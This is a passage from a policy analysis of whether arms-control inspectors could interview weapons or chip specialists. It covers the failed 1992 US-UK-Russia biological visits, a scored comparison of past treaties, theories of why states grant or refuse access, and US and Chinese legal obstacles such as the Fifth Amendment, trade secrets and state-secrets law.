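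The two sides also argued about where a site ended. Berdsk and Omutninsk shared their grounds with other organisations that worried the visitors. Russia offered access to these neighbours only if the visitors gave up other sites from their quota of four. The visitors could therefore be a few metres from a scientist's laboratory and still have no access to him.

#### What Russian teams did in America and Britain

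At Vigo, the Russians inspected a plant that the United States had equipped during the Second World War to grow anthrax and fill weapons. Pfizer, a drug company, later took over the plant, and by 1994 the old military equipment was in ruins. The Russians then went to Pfizer's site in Groton. The company feared for its commercial secrets and let the visits go ahead only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened personally. David Kelly thought the visits were unlikely to have harmed the company, but they alarmed the American drug industry.

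Evans Medical in Liverpool had a much easier time. The Russians suspected it of making anthrax, when it had in fact packaged anthrax vaccine, made elsewhere, for British troops in the Gulf War. Advisers from the foreign and defence ministries helped the company handle the Russians' access requests and show that it had never worked on weapons. The accounts of these return visits concentrate on the buildings the Russians wanted to see, so it is hard to tell how much they used their right to interview staff.

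### Why the process collapsed

The talks that followed were about military sites. In London in April 1994, the Americans and British gave a confidential account of their past weapons programmes, and Russia gave nothing in return. Negotiators also worked on "Rules of the Road" for future visits. The rules limited each visit to two days and required both sides to agree on its objectives. David Kelly thought such terms would leave visitors too little contact with the staff.

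Russia presented its own history at a meeting in Moscow that autumn, but the other two governments found it badly incomplete. The 1999 parliamentary answer dates the meeting to September, but David Kelly gives 11 and 12 October, and an American who attended also remembered October. The three sides met once more a year later and achieved almost nothing. In April 1996 Russia's foreign minister, Yevgeny Primakov, wrote to the American secretary of state, who never replied. No American or British team had entered a Russian military biological site under the agreement.

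David Kelly put much of the blame on Russia, which would not fully account for its programme or open its military sites. He also faulted the Western governments for turning to other problems with Russia that looked easier to solve. He had mixed feelings about the return visits. They let Russia change the subject from its own violations to invented American ones, and he thought tougher negotiators might have avoided them. But he also thought the visits had kept the process going and had probably made it easier for the directors of secret Russian laboratories to accept foreign visitors.

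David Franz, an American military scientist, was at the Moscow talks in 1994. In an interview with the Virtual Biosecurity Center (2011), he remembered haggling over how many laboratories each side could visit, how many inspectors could come and what the host could cover up. Most Russian laboratory heads would not admit to having made weapons, and he came to think trying to force them was a mistake. He would have sent more scientists to work with the Russians on a common problem.

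The smallpox admission at Koltsovo gives Franz some support because it came from technical staff before their superiors stepped in. The United States and other countries later ran friendlier programmes that paid for exchanges and civilian research by former weapons scientists. However, David Kelly found that these built some confidence but rarely revealed much about past weapons work. Scientists may talk more freely to colleagues than to accusers, but their government can still forbid them to discuss the past.

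Alibek's testimony suggests a simpler reason for the failure. If Soviet officials were willing to deceive visitors in 1991, and many of the same directors still ran the institutes later, more courteous or longer visits might not have changed much. However, Alibek left before the 1993 and 1994 visits, so he could not say from experience what the Russian government wanted by then. According to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*, Russia's official position is that it has no biological weapons and no illegal programme to develop them.

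The visits had a lasting effect in the United States. David Kelly counts the anger they caused at Pfizer and in the wider drug industry among the reasons Washington rejected the draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001. The American government had accepted Russian visitors to keep its own access to Russia, but private companies bore much of the burden and had little to gain.

### Was Russia an equal?

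In September 1992 Russia was negotiating from weakness. It had admitted to a serious violation, and the United States and Britain had not. The statement lists the steps Russia had taken to meet their concerns but has no matching list for either of them, and Russia had to open its sites first. Russia also needed money. The Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons* describes some fifty research and production centres across the former Soviet Union that had worked wholly or partly on the weapons programme. Their funding collapsed, and thousands of scientists lost their jobs or had too little work.

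But Russia was still a nuclear power with a veto in the Security Council, and it was able to keep its military laboratories closed. It also obtained four visits in return for the four it received from the United States and Britain together, not counting the St Petersburg inquiry, although the agreement did not specify whether those two countries counted as one side or two. The Soviet Union had already demanded return visits in 1990, when it was still a superpower, so Western aid cannot explain the demand.

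Russia was therefore less than an equal when it agreed to the interviews, but it was strong enough to insist on reciprocity and to keep the visits away from its military sites. The access it gave was close to volunteered. The United States and Britain had ended their programmes decades earlier and did not need Russian money, yet they agreed to let a rival's experts interview staff on their territory, including at private companies.

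## Why the pattern exists: four explanations tested

The record so far suggests a simple argument about whether the United States and China would let inspectors question each other's specialists:

1. Only states under pressure have granted strong personnel access.
2. No state has granted it to an equal.
3. The United States and China are equals.
4. So neither will grant it to the other.

"Equals" here means that neither side can give the other orders, though they differ in wealth, allies and technology. The argument is weak where it infers the future from the past. In 1985 the same reasoning would have ruled out American inspectors living beside a Soviet missile plant, since no superpower had ever allowed that, yet the Soviet Union agreed to it two years later. The argument works only if whatever stopped equals from accepting intrusive access before would stop them again, so it depends on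 why the pattern exists.

### The cases side by side

The table scores each case from zero to two on five of the six questions from the opening section. Two means that the terms favored inspectors, for instance by letting them ask for anyone or keep officials out of the room. One means a partial right, and zero means that the state kept control or that inspectors had no such right. A question mark means that the text or the accounts do not settle the answer, so the total is a range. The sixth question, whether the other side owes the same, gets a yes or a no. The scores are rough and measure the terms on offer, which in Iraq were far better than the results.

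| Case | Type | Who chooses | Who attends | Where | State refusal | Names | Total (of 10) | Same duty on the other side? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1919 | Imposed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Iraq, 2002 | Imposed | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 | No |
| Iran, 2010 | Imposed | 2 | ? | ? | 2 | 0 | 4–8 | No |
| Syria, 2013 | Imposed | 2 | ? | ? | 2 | 0 | 4–8 | No |
| South Africa, 1993 | Volunteered | 2 | ? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3–5 | No |
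| Libya, 2003–2008 | Volunteered | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | No |
| South Korea, 2004 | Volunteered | ? | ? | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0–4 | No |
| North Korea, 2008 (never held) | Volunteered | ? | ? | ? | 0 | 0 | 0–6 | No |
| Euratom Treaty, 1957 | Negotiated | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 | Yes |
| INF, START I and New START | Negotiated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Biological weapons forms | Negotiated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
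| Chemical Weapons Convention, plant staff | Negotiated | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, witnesses | Negotiated | 1 | ? | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4–6 | Yes |
| American, British and Russian statement, 1992 | Negotiated | ? | ? | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1–5 | Yes |

Iraq is the outlier, with ten points. Germany scores zero, although the Allies dictated its terms. If Iraq is left out, the scores of the imposed and negotiated cases overlap. The Chemical Weapons Convention's clause on witnesses could even score as high as the order to Syria, though it covers victims and nurses rather than weapons designers.

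The first two premises therefore hold only for private interviews with weapons specialists and full lists of their names. The claim that strong access comes only from pressure rests largely on evidence from one country.

### Sovereignty and the veto

Under international law, a state has to accept only the inspections it has agreed to. The main exception comes from the UN Charter, in which member states promise in advance to carry out the Security Council's binding decisions. Such a decision needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and no vote against it from the five permanent members: the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France. When the Council only recommends ways to settle a dispute peacefully, a country involved in the dispute has to abstain. The Charter has no such rule for enforcement resolutions under Chapter VII, so China could veto an order against itself. The other members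 can't remove this protection by amending the Charter, because an amendment needs the approval of all five permanent members.

This century's orders fit the explanation well. Iraq, Iran and Syria had no veto. The United States and China voted for all three orders, knowing that nobody could impose the same demand on them.

Even against a state without a veto, a Security Council order depends on the five permanent members staying united. In *A New Approach*, a Carnegie Endowment paper written before inspectors returned to Iraq, Mathews (2002) argued that the successes of the 1990s had depended on that unity. She wanted a multinational force strong enough to get inspectors into any building at once, but thought interviews might go better without soldiers.

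Sovereignty poorly explains the strength of the access. The victors of 1919 did not need Germany's free consent, yet they asked for no interviews. The members of Euratom were all sovereign, yet they accepted a court that could order inspections. In 1923, when Germany complained about its duty under the Treaty of Versailles to let foreign ships through the Kiel Canal, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that the power to take on such duties by treaty is part of being sovereign.

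Governments that object to foreign questioning on sovereignty grounds are usually worried about something else, such as the risk to their secrets or scientists. The sovereignty explanation implies that the United States and China will give inspectors access to their specialists only by agreement, but it gives no reason to expect a weak agreement.

### Need

Inspectors may not have needed to interview people very often. Missile silos are large and easy to see, so an inspector who can count them learns little more by interviewing the officer in charge. In Iraq, by contrast, the records were gone, so inspectors needed people's memories.

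Several other cases fit this explanation. South Africa had destroyed its bomb drawings and South Korea had dismantled its laboratories, and inspectors talked to the scientists in both countries. Among equals, interviews appear in the Chemical Weapons Convention and the 1992 statement on biological weapons, which cover fields where peaceful and military work can look alike, but not in the missile treaties. The IAEA's standard agreement also fits, because it mainly covered nuclear material, which inspectors can weigh and measure.

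Iran and biological weapons are harder to explain this way. In 2015 the IAEA still had questions about Iran's past weapons research, and the researchers were the obvious people to ask, yet the nuclear agreement left interviews out. Inspectors probably need to talk to people more for biological weapons than for any others, but the treaty that bans these weapons has no inspectors. Governments may consider interviews because they are needed and still not agree to them.

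If this explanation is right, what a future treaty limits matters more than the rivalry between its parties. A treaty that limits large machines might never mention interviews, but one that limits research, or the skill needed to make something, would have to address them because inspectors can't count what an engineer knows.

### Exposure

An inspector who checks whether a state is cheating also learns other things, some of which would help an attacker or a competitor. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), the political scientists Coe and Vaynman treat the military side of this problem as the main obstacle to arms control. In their model, one state might secretly build a weapon, and another wants to be sure that it doesn't. A deal would spare both states an arms race or a war. But it works only if inspectors see enough to deter cheating, and so little of military value that their own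 government would rather keep the deal than exploit what they have learned.

If we ignore the discount on future gains, the first test is:

(p + d(1 − p)) × S ≥ pG − k

Here p is the chance that a secret attempt to build the weapon succeeds in a given period, and d is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. G is how much better off the cheat would be with the weapon than under punishment, k is the cost of trying, and S is the value of the deal, which the cheat stands to lose. The deal ends if the attempt succeeds, because the new weapon then becomes known, or if the other side detects the attempt before it succeeds.

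In an invented example, an attempt to build a weapon uses resources worth 1 and has a one in ten chance of producing a weapon worth 50, so the temptation to cheat is 4. If the deal is worth 10, inspectors have to catch at least a third of the attempts that fail. But inspections good enough to catch more than a quarter would also reveal where to strike, and the inspecting government would then prefer to attack. No level of inspection would both deter cheating and avoid an attack, so there is no deal.

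Without the second test, some deal would always be possible in the model, however tempting it was to cheat, because the inspected state could open everything without losing anything.

#### The evidence from three rivalries

Coe and Vaynman draw evidence from Iraq, where the Special Security Office was responsible for both hiding weapons programmes and guarding Saddam Hussein. Inspectors needed to interview its staff to confirm that the programmes had ended, but the answers could also have helped someone kill Saddam. He had reason to fear this, since the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with plotters. On captured tapes, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

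Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces partly because they would have shown how badly prepared it was. In 1933 the First Lord of the Admiralty worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard". France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it. Large warships were easier to limit because they took years to build, and spies and newspapers could follow their construction. The great powers limited those ships without inspections but failed to limit armies or air forces.

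The Cold War evidence complicates the explanation from need. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles and bombers, with inspections on the other side's territory. The Soviet Union refused the inspections, and American officials privately had doubts about them too. By 1972 satellites could count silos and missile submarines but not the missiles themselves, so the two sides limited launchers, which they could check without letting anyone in. Cold War inspectors had little need for access to people partly because negotiators avoided subjects that would have required it.

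The INF Treaty shows that better methods can reduce exposure. The Soviet Union made a banned missile and a permitted one at the same plant, and their first stages looked identical. American engineers built a scanner for the plant's gate that could tell the missiles apart by their second stages without revealing much else about the permitted one. The scanner helped make inspections acceptable to both sides.

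#### Doubts about the explanation

Coe and Vaynman judge how dangerous inspections were largely from what officials believed at the time, and officials can exaggerate. By the mid-1980s Soviet political leaders had concluded that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Iraq may also have had another reason to resist. Coe and Vaynman accept that it planned to restart its weapons programmes once sanctions ended, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that it would have had no reason to refuse even the most intrusive inspections if these had not been dangerous. They also study only three rivalries, though these account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries.

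Politics may also come before exposure. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that rivals must be seriously open to a deal before anyone can usefully work on how to check it. Vaynman has since added domestic politics to her account. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, her 2026 book argues that uncertainty from a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible. The INF talks fit both views, because the scanner arrived at about the same time as Mikhail Gorbachev. It is hard to tell how much the scanner would have helped in talks with his predecessors.

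#### Why people are harder to shield than missiles

No device can separate an engineer's secrets from the rest of what she knows. An engineer who explains why a production line failed may also reveal how to build a better one. South Africa's limits on subjects and interviewers came closest to a solution, but they depended on everyone in the room following them.

Exposure explains why states that give up weapons are more open, since a government that has already dismantled its bombs has fewer military secrets to lose when the designers talk. It also explains why an official sits in on interviews under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and why Iran refused to let foreigners question scientists who were being targeted by assassins. The American and British promises of 1992 fit less well, because both governments evidently thought that access to Russian laboratories was worth some exposure.

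If this explanation is right, a future treaty would allow narrow questions with a supervisor in the room, and interview rights would be weakest where specialists know the most. Technology with civilian uses makes this worse. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that control is hardest when military and civilian uses are difficult to tell apart and the technology is used throughout both the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors then have to look closely, and they can see more that has nothing to do with the treaty. Advanced chips are an example.

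### Reciprocity

A government may ask for less once it realises that its rival can ask for the same. The best example comes from the chemical weapons talks, where the argument was mainly about access to sites in general rather than interviews. The same governments later agreed on the interview clause.

#### An American demand

In early 1984 President Ronald Reagan decided to propose a worldwide ban on chemical weapons with an "anywhere-anytime challenge inspection regime" for military and government sites. The White House directive recording his decision, *US Initiative to Ban Chemical Weapons*, also told officials to look for ways to protect sensitive American sites from these inspections. The proposal's sincerity is hard to judge. A government that expected a refusal would have had less reason to plan for inspections at home, but Reagan also wanted to keep modernising American chemical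 weapons until a ban took effect and ordered a publicity campaign for both policies. The intelligence agencies, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the State Department had warned against proposing something the United States could not itself accept.

Vice-President George Bush presented the draft in Geneva on 18 April. In his speech, recorded in the Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Two Hundred and Sixtieth Plenary Meeting* (1984), he called the scheme an "open invitation". Every member would open all its military, government-owned and government-controlled facilities at short notice. Bush admitted that this would have drawbacks and said that the United States would accept them.

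The duty applied to both countries but fell more heavily on the Soviet Union. The Soviet state owned nearly all of the country's industry, so the proposal covered almost every Soviet chemical plant. Many American plants belonged to private companies and fell outside it. The popular phrase "anywhere, any time" therefore overstated what the United States was offering.

#### Soviet acceptance and American retreat

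Moscow dismissed the draft at once, according to a chronology from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). In 1986, American officials still named the Soviet refusal of short-notice inspections as a key obstacle, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Stall on Chemical Arms, U.S. Aides Say*. On 6 August 1987, the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, accepted challenge inspections with no right of refusal. The Christian Science Monitor's *ARMS CONTROL. New Soviet proposals on chemical weapons and arms in space* reported that the American delegation said it was studying the offer with interest. By the end of that year, FAS judged that the Soviet Union had agreed to all the main parts of the 1984 American inspection plan, although many important details remained open.

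In July 1991 the United States backed away, joining Australia, Britain and Japan in proposing a weaker version that gave the inspected state more room to protect sensitive places. Bush, who had issued the open invitation, was now president. *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a hostile brief from the conservative Heritage Foundation, describes the change as a unilateral concession that helped speed up the talks. Negotiators agreed on the final text in August 1992. It provides for challenge inspections that a state can't refuse but can delay and restrict.

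The INF talks had gone much the same way. The United States asked for inspections at any missile-related site, and American officials grew nervous as the Soviet Union became more willing. The Soviets once offered to let inspectors inside missile factories when the Americans had asked only to stand at the gates. American officials joked that Soviet inspectors could demand entry to a breakfast cereal factory, and the CIA recommended no inspections at all.

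Soviet acceptance may not have been the only cause of the American retreat in the chemical talks. By 1991 the Cold War was ending, and the American government had less reason to fear Soviet cheating than in 1984. But the worry about American secrets had been present from the start, in Reagan's own directive, and it became harder to ignore once Soviet inspections became a real possibility.

#### Where reciprocity fails as an explanation

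Reciprocity alone does not determine how strong access is. Germany in 1919 had no reciprocal rights, yet access there was not strong, and Euratom, whose members share the same duties, scores higher than Libya.

Mutual duties can also make access easier to get, as return visits seem to have done in Russia. Reciprocity is closely tied to exposure, because governments soften their demands when they think of their own secrets. But it also implies that the opening demands in a future negotiation will be a poor guide to the final text, and that the rules each government is willing to explain to its own companies will be a better one.

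### How much the missing precedents prove

With so few cases, the explanations are hard to separate. The Security Council orders inspections in countries it suspects of hiding weapons, so pressure and the need for witnesses tend to occur together, and both were strong in Iraq. Germany in 1919 and South Korea in 2004 come closest to separating the two. The Allies had great power over Germany, but they were mostly checking soldiers, guns and factories, and they asked for no interviews. South Korea faced little pressure, but the laboratories were gone, and inspectors interviewed the scientists. Both cases suggest that the need for witnesses explains interviews better than pressure does, although two cases are weak evidence.

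The record is also incomplete. If officials never make a demand because they think it is hopeless, the treaty looks the same as one in which nobody needed to ask, so the other side's likely refusal doesn't show. Informal conversations between inspectors and engineers often go unrecorded too, so the record understates how much access inspectors had.

The lack of precedents is stronger evidence if many negotiations tested whether rivals would accept private interviews. Ten of the negotiated texts discussed so far, from the IAEA statute of 1956 to New START in 2010, give inspectors no right to a private interview. These include the failed draft protocol on biological weapons. If rivals accepted private interviews half the time, the chance that ten independent texts would all omit them would be about one in a thousand. Ten independent omissions would therefore look like strong evidence that rivals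 will never accept them.

But eight of the ten texts deal with missiles, nuclear explosions or nuclear material, which inspectors can count, measure or detect by other means. If those eight omit private interviews because inspectors didn't need them, we can learn almost nothing from them about what rivals would refuse. Only the Chemical Weapons Convention and the draft protocol remain, and rivals with an even chance of accepting private interviews in each text would leave them out of both one time in four. Because the draft largely copied the Convention, the two omissions are even weaker evidence that rivals would refuse.

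If exposure explains the silence, the eight are much stronger evidence. Governments would have chosen to limit silos and launchers partly to keep foreigners away from their laboratories and staff, and the lack of interviews would result from that choice. The American and Soviet talks of the 1960s and 1970s suggest that this happened, at least with inspections in general. Nobody is known to have proposed private interviews in those talks, so we can only guess how either side would have answered.

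The chemical and biological texts are the better evidence because their negotiators had a strong reason to want access to people. They included interviews in both texts, which counts against the idea that equals will always refuse them, but they also kept an official in the room. A United States–China treaty that depended on what specialists know would probably start from the same terms, and whichever side wanted private interviews would have to show how the other could protect its secrets without an official present.

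## Constitutional, secrecy and privacy objections

Even if the United States and China agreed to supervised interviews, each would still have to carry out the agreement under its own law. A government can agree to open a laboratory, lift a secrecy rule or grant an export licence, because those protections belong to the state. But an engineer's right not to incriminate herself belongs to her, and a trade secret belongs to the company that developed it. American courts enforce such rights against the government, so a president could promise China an interview in good faith and then be unable to deliver it. Chinese courts cannot strike down a law as unconstitutional, and Beijing could lift most of the legal barriers to an interview in Shanghai.

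Most of the American barriers have a way round them too, but it takes a new statute, a judge or money.

### Treaties and the US Constitution

Clarice Covert killed her husband, an American air force sergeant, at a base in England. A U.S. court-martial convicted her under an agreement with Britain that let American military courts try such cases. Covert, a civilian, argued that she had a right to a jury, and the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for her in *Reid v. Covert* (1957). Justice Hugo Black wrote that no agreement with a foreign nation can give Congress, or any other branch of government, power free from the restraints of the Constitution.

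Only three other justices joined Black's opinion. Two more agreed that Covert should win, but on the narrower ground that the military could not try civilian dependants for capital crimes in peacetime. The famous sentence therefore never had majority support, but lawyers still treat it as settled. Spiro wrote in *Treaties, international law, and constitutional rights* that perhaps no other rule of American foreign relations law was so widely accepted.

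Spiro also gives the best reply to it. In the nineteenth century, treaties on extradition, the settlement of foreign claims and American consular courts abroad overrode rights that people could otherwise have claimed. He adds that letting a treaty prevail would be less dangerous than it once was, because human rights treaties now protect individuals. But he concedes that treaty makers have accepted the rule, so the conflict rarely comes up.

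One conflict did arise, over testimony. In the 1850s a federal judge in San Francisco ordered the French consul to appear as a witness, although a treaty exempted consuls. A defendant wanted his evidence, and the Constitution gives defendants the right to call witnesses. France was furious. The court then found that the Constitution did not require the consul's testimony. That settled the case, but the diplomatic quarrel continued. The secretary of state insisted that the Constitution prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it, and the United States afterwards refused to exempt consuls from testifying in new agreements. Negotiators of a treaty on chip specialists would probably take the same approach and write the interview clause to fit the Constitution from the start.

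A treaty can still expand federal power at the expense of the states. *Constitutional Limitations on the Treaty Power* quotes a 1920 decision in which the Supreme Court let Congress protect migratory birds under a treaty, despite Missouri's objection that the birds were a state matter. By the same reasoning, Arizona probably could not keep inspectors out of a chip plant by arguing that factories are a state matter.

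### Consent, warrants and the 1998 Act

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and it protects businesses as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that a federal safety inspector needed a warrant to enter the working areas of a plumbing and electrical firm in Idaho when the owner objected. The Court also held that the inspector could get a warrant by showing that a neutral plan had selected the firm, even without evidence of wrongdoing.

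Congress based the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 on this distinction. The procedure is in Title 22 of the U.S. Code (*Foreign Relations and Intercourse*).

1. The government sends the plant a written notice, which includes the inspectors' names and titles.
2. It asks the owner or the person in charge for consent, which they may withhold "for any reason or no reason".
3. If they refuse a routine inspection, the government asks a judge for an administrative warrant, normally without the plant taking part. It has to show, among other things, that the plant is subject to inspection and that the OPCW selected it properly. If it does, the judge must issue the warrant promptly.
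4. If they refuse a challenge inspection, the government needs a criminal search warrant. This requires probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that someone has broken the law.

The last step could put the United States in breach of the Convention, which gives a state no right to refuse a challenge inspection. Another government might base its accusation on intelligence that it will not show to an American judge, and without evidence the judge would have to refuse. The Act also lets the president deny any inspection that may threaten national security, which is equally hard to reconcile with the Convention. A chip treaty that relied on inspections after an accusation would face the same problem at private plants.

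The statute's warrant provisions do not mention interviews, but the regulations do. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that hosts inspectors at private plants, sets out its rules in *Initial and Routine Inspections of Declared Facilities*. Inspectors may hold "formal interviews of facility personnel", and an owner who consents to an inspection also consents to interviews with staff. The owner has four hours to decide before the bureau seeks a warrant.

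The 1998 system lets inspectors reach an engineer through the owner's consent or a warrant, but neither obliges her to answer questions. The owner cannot waive the engineer's constitutional rights, and a warrant only authorises a search.

Another section of the U.S. Code bars the government from making people waive a constitutional right for the Convention's purposes in return for a federal contract or benefit. That ban covers only chemical weapons, so a future Congress could try to make interviews a condition of federal subsidies for American chip plants, which have received billions of dollars. But courts limit such conditions even without a statute, and a company's signature on a grant agreement would not bind its staff.

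The United States ratified the Convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the Act until 18 months later. The first draft of the rules for private plants, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (1999), went out for public comment in July 1999. A chip treaty could start with a similar gap unless Congress passed the necessary law before the treaty took effect.

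### Can Washington make an engineer answer?

The Fifth Amendment protects people from having to testify against themselves. In the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, the American government reconciles this with the Convention's interview clause by saying that individual staff are "not absolutely required to answer questions". If someone refuses, the United States must still supply the necessary information in some other way, and it expects inspectors to report the refusal. In challenge inspections, it also claims the right to negotiate limits on the interviews.

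This approach avoids a constitutional dispute, but it concedes more than the Constitution requires. The Fifth Amendment covers only answers that could help to convict the speaker of a crime. An engineer who has broken no law cannot use it to protect her employer's methods or to avoid uncomfortable questions. Courts, grand juries and congressional committees routinely compel unwilling people to testify. Companies have no Fifth Amendment privilege, so the government can demand their records even when an employee may stay silent.

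#### Immunity

The government can compel a witness to give answers that might be incriminating by granting immunity. Charles Kastigar refused to answer a grand jury's questions despite an immunity order, and a court jailed him for contempt. In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court upheld the order. The Court reasoned that Kastigar was as well protected as if he had stayed silent, because prosecutors could not use his answers, or any evidence derived from them, against him. If prosecutors later charge such a witness, they must prove that all their evidence came from sources independent of the compelled testimony.

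That can be very hard to prove. Congress gave Oliver North, a White House aide, immunity for his televised testimony on secret arms sales to Iran. A jury later convicted him of several crimes, but an appeals court set the convictions aside because his testimony might have influenced the witnesses at his trial. A government that immunised a chip engineer to satisfy foreign inspectors might have to give up prosecuting her. It could still use what she said against her boss, since immunity protects only the witness.

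The immunity statute covers testimony to federal courts, federal agencies and Congress, but not to foreign inspectors. Congress could extend it, or the Commerce Department could hold the hearing itself and put the inspectors' questions to the engineer. Federal courts can already order people to give testimony for use in a foreign or international tribunal, though witnesses keep their privileges. An inspectorate probably would not count as a tribunal, because it does not settle disputes. The United States and China can also ask each other to take a witness's testimony under an agreement on criminal cases signed in 2000, but either may refuse if the request would harm its sovereignty or security.

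#### Fear of a foreign prosecutor

Many engineers at American plants were born abroad, and some might worry more about Chinese prosecutors than American ones. In *United States v. Balsys* (1998), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination does not cover fear of foreign prosecution. Justice Department investigators had wanted to question Aloyzas Balsys, who immigrated in 1961, about what he had done between 1940 and 1944. He refused because he feared prosecution abroad.

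The Court left a narrow opening for witnesses who can prove that American and foreign officials are in effect prosecuting them together. Tuttle (2010), in *"Cooperative Prosecution" and the Fifth Amendment Privilege Against Self-Incrimination*, argues that the Constitution requires this exception, but found that every witness who had tried to use it had failed. An inspection treaty might give a witness a better chance. If it required both countries to make secret chip production a crime and to share what their inspectors learned, an engineer could argue with some force that the two governments were acting jointly. Negotiators could weaken the argument by barring both countries from prosecuting people on the basis of their interviews.

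### Trade secrets and deemed exports

Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency data about its pesticides to sell them in the United States. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, so the government may owe compensation for disclosing them. Monsanto had a claim only for data it submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the law promised confidentiality. When it submitted later data to get permission to sell, the company knew that the agency might disclose it.

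A 2015 decision makes it harder for Washington to use the same reasoning on chip makers by warning them in advance. The Court refused to apply that reasoning to raisin growers because being allowed to sell ordinary produce is not a special favour from the government, and a chip company could argue the same about chips.

The Constitution lets the government take a trade secret for a public purpose if it pays the owner. The 1998 Act already provides for such payment in the case of chemical plants. Under the U.S. Code, a company that loses a secret through an inspection can sue the United States, which cannot claim immunity. The company must first produce enough evidence that someone divulged or took its information without authorisation, and the government must then disprove the claim. The court considers, among other things, whether the technology emerged elsewhere within a reasonable time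 after the inspection.

For chips, this last test could take years to settle. If a Chinese plant adopted the same etching step 18 months after an interview in Arizona, its engineers might have learned it from the interview, from a shared supplier or from their own experiments. The penalties would also cause trouble. The 1998 Act imposes at least ten years of sanctions on an inspector whose conduct makes the United States liable, and at least five years on a government that knowingly helped the inspector leak confidential business information. The president can waive the sanctions on a country. Congress wrote these rules for the staff of an international organisation with many members. In a treaty between two countries, the United States would have to consider sanctions against the only other party after every leak by a Chinese inspector.

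#### When an answer counts as an export

American export rules cover knowledge as well as goods. If an engineer in Arizona explains controlled technology to a foreign national, the law treats the conversation as an export, called a *deemed export*, to the country where the listener most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. The engineer might therefore need no licence to answer a Dutch inspector's question but break the law by giving a Chinese inspector the same answer. A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison.

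Many of an inspector's questions would be harmless under these rules. An engineer could usually confirm that a production line had stood idle in March, since this does not help anyone make a chip. But she would need permission to explain which change in temperature and gas flow got it running again. Inspectors would often want to ask for such technical details to test her answer about the idle line.

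Export controls are the easiest obstacle in legal terms because they are entirely the state's to lift. The Commerce Department can issue a licence or write a general exception, and its rules already contain an exception for chemical weapons inspections. Such permission can be narrow. According to BIS, an owner's consent to a chemical inspection excludes weapons technology, which staff may not reveal to inspectors without separate authorisation. The plant is responsible for pointing out such technology to the American escorts. A chip treaty would similarly need to specify which parts of an engineer's knowledge could be disclosed, and Washington would have to exempt some of the information that its export controls exist to keep from China.

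### What a Chinese engineer may tell a foreign official

No Chinese law forbids an engineer to talk to foreigners about work. Several laws restrict what she may tell them, and they overlap.

| Law | What it could cover in an interview | Who can authorise disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| State Secrets Law, revised 2024 | Anything the state has classified, including in science, technology and the economy | The responsible authorities, under state approval rules |
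| Counter-Espionage Law, revised 2023 | Illegally giving foreigners secrets, intelligence or other material that bears on national security | No separate permit, but the ban covers only illegal disclosure |
| Data Security Law, 2021 | Records stored in China that a foreign court or law enforcement body requests | The "competent authorities" |
| Personal Information Protection Law, 2021 | Personal information, including names of colleagues | The same authorities for foreign courts and law enforcement; a treaty may set the terms for transfers abroad |
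| Export Control Law, 2020 | Controlled technology passed to a foreign person or organisation | Usually the Ministry of Commerce |

The Data Security Law may not cover an answer given from memory, because it defines data as a record of information. It would cover a chart that an engineer opens on her laptop. It is also unclear whether a treaty inspectorate counts as a law enforcement body, and few engineers would want a court to settle these questions in their own case.

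The State Secrets Law is the larger problem, because an engineer cannot always tell what is secret. In 2010 a Beijing court sentenced Xue Feng, an American geologist, to eight years in prison over a database of Chinese oil wells. His supporters say the authorities classified the database only after he had arranged the sale. Someone who illegally supplies state secrets to foreigners can get life in prison, and in the gravest cases the death penalty. The engineer and her manager cannot remove that risk themselves, so both would want written permission from the authorities that covers the particular subject.

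The law also lets the state control where an interview takes place. People who handle state secrets need approval to travel abroad, and restrictions continue for a period after they leave the job. A treaty could provide for interviews in Geneva, but the engineer would still need Beijing's permission to travel there.

Beijing can give such permission when it wants. For years it prevented the American board that oversees company auditors from fully inspecting audit firms in China, partly on grounds of state secrecy. Congress then threatened to remove Chinese companies from American stock exchanges, and in August 2022 the two sides signed an agreement. That autumn the board's inspectors spent nine weeks in Hong Kong reviewing audit files and questioning audit staff, and the board reported that it had complete access. According to the Chinese regulator, the terms provided for Chinese officials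 to take part in the interviews. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies had announced that they would leave the New York exchange, so Beijing may have kept the files it cared about most out of reach.

The case shows that Chinese secrecy law allows American officials to question Chinese professionals once the state has approved it. However, those professionals were auditors, not chip specialists, and Beijing was under commercial pressure.

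### Names on a list

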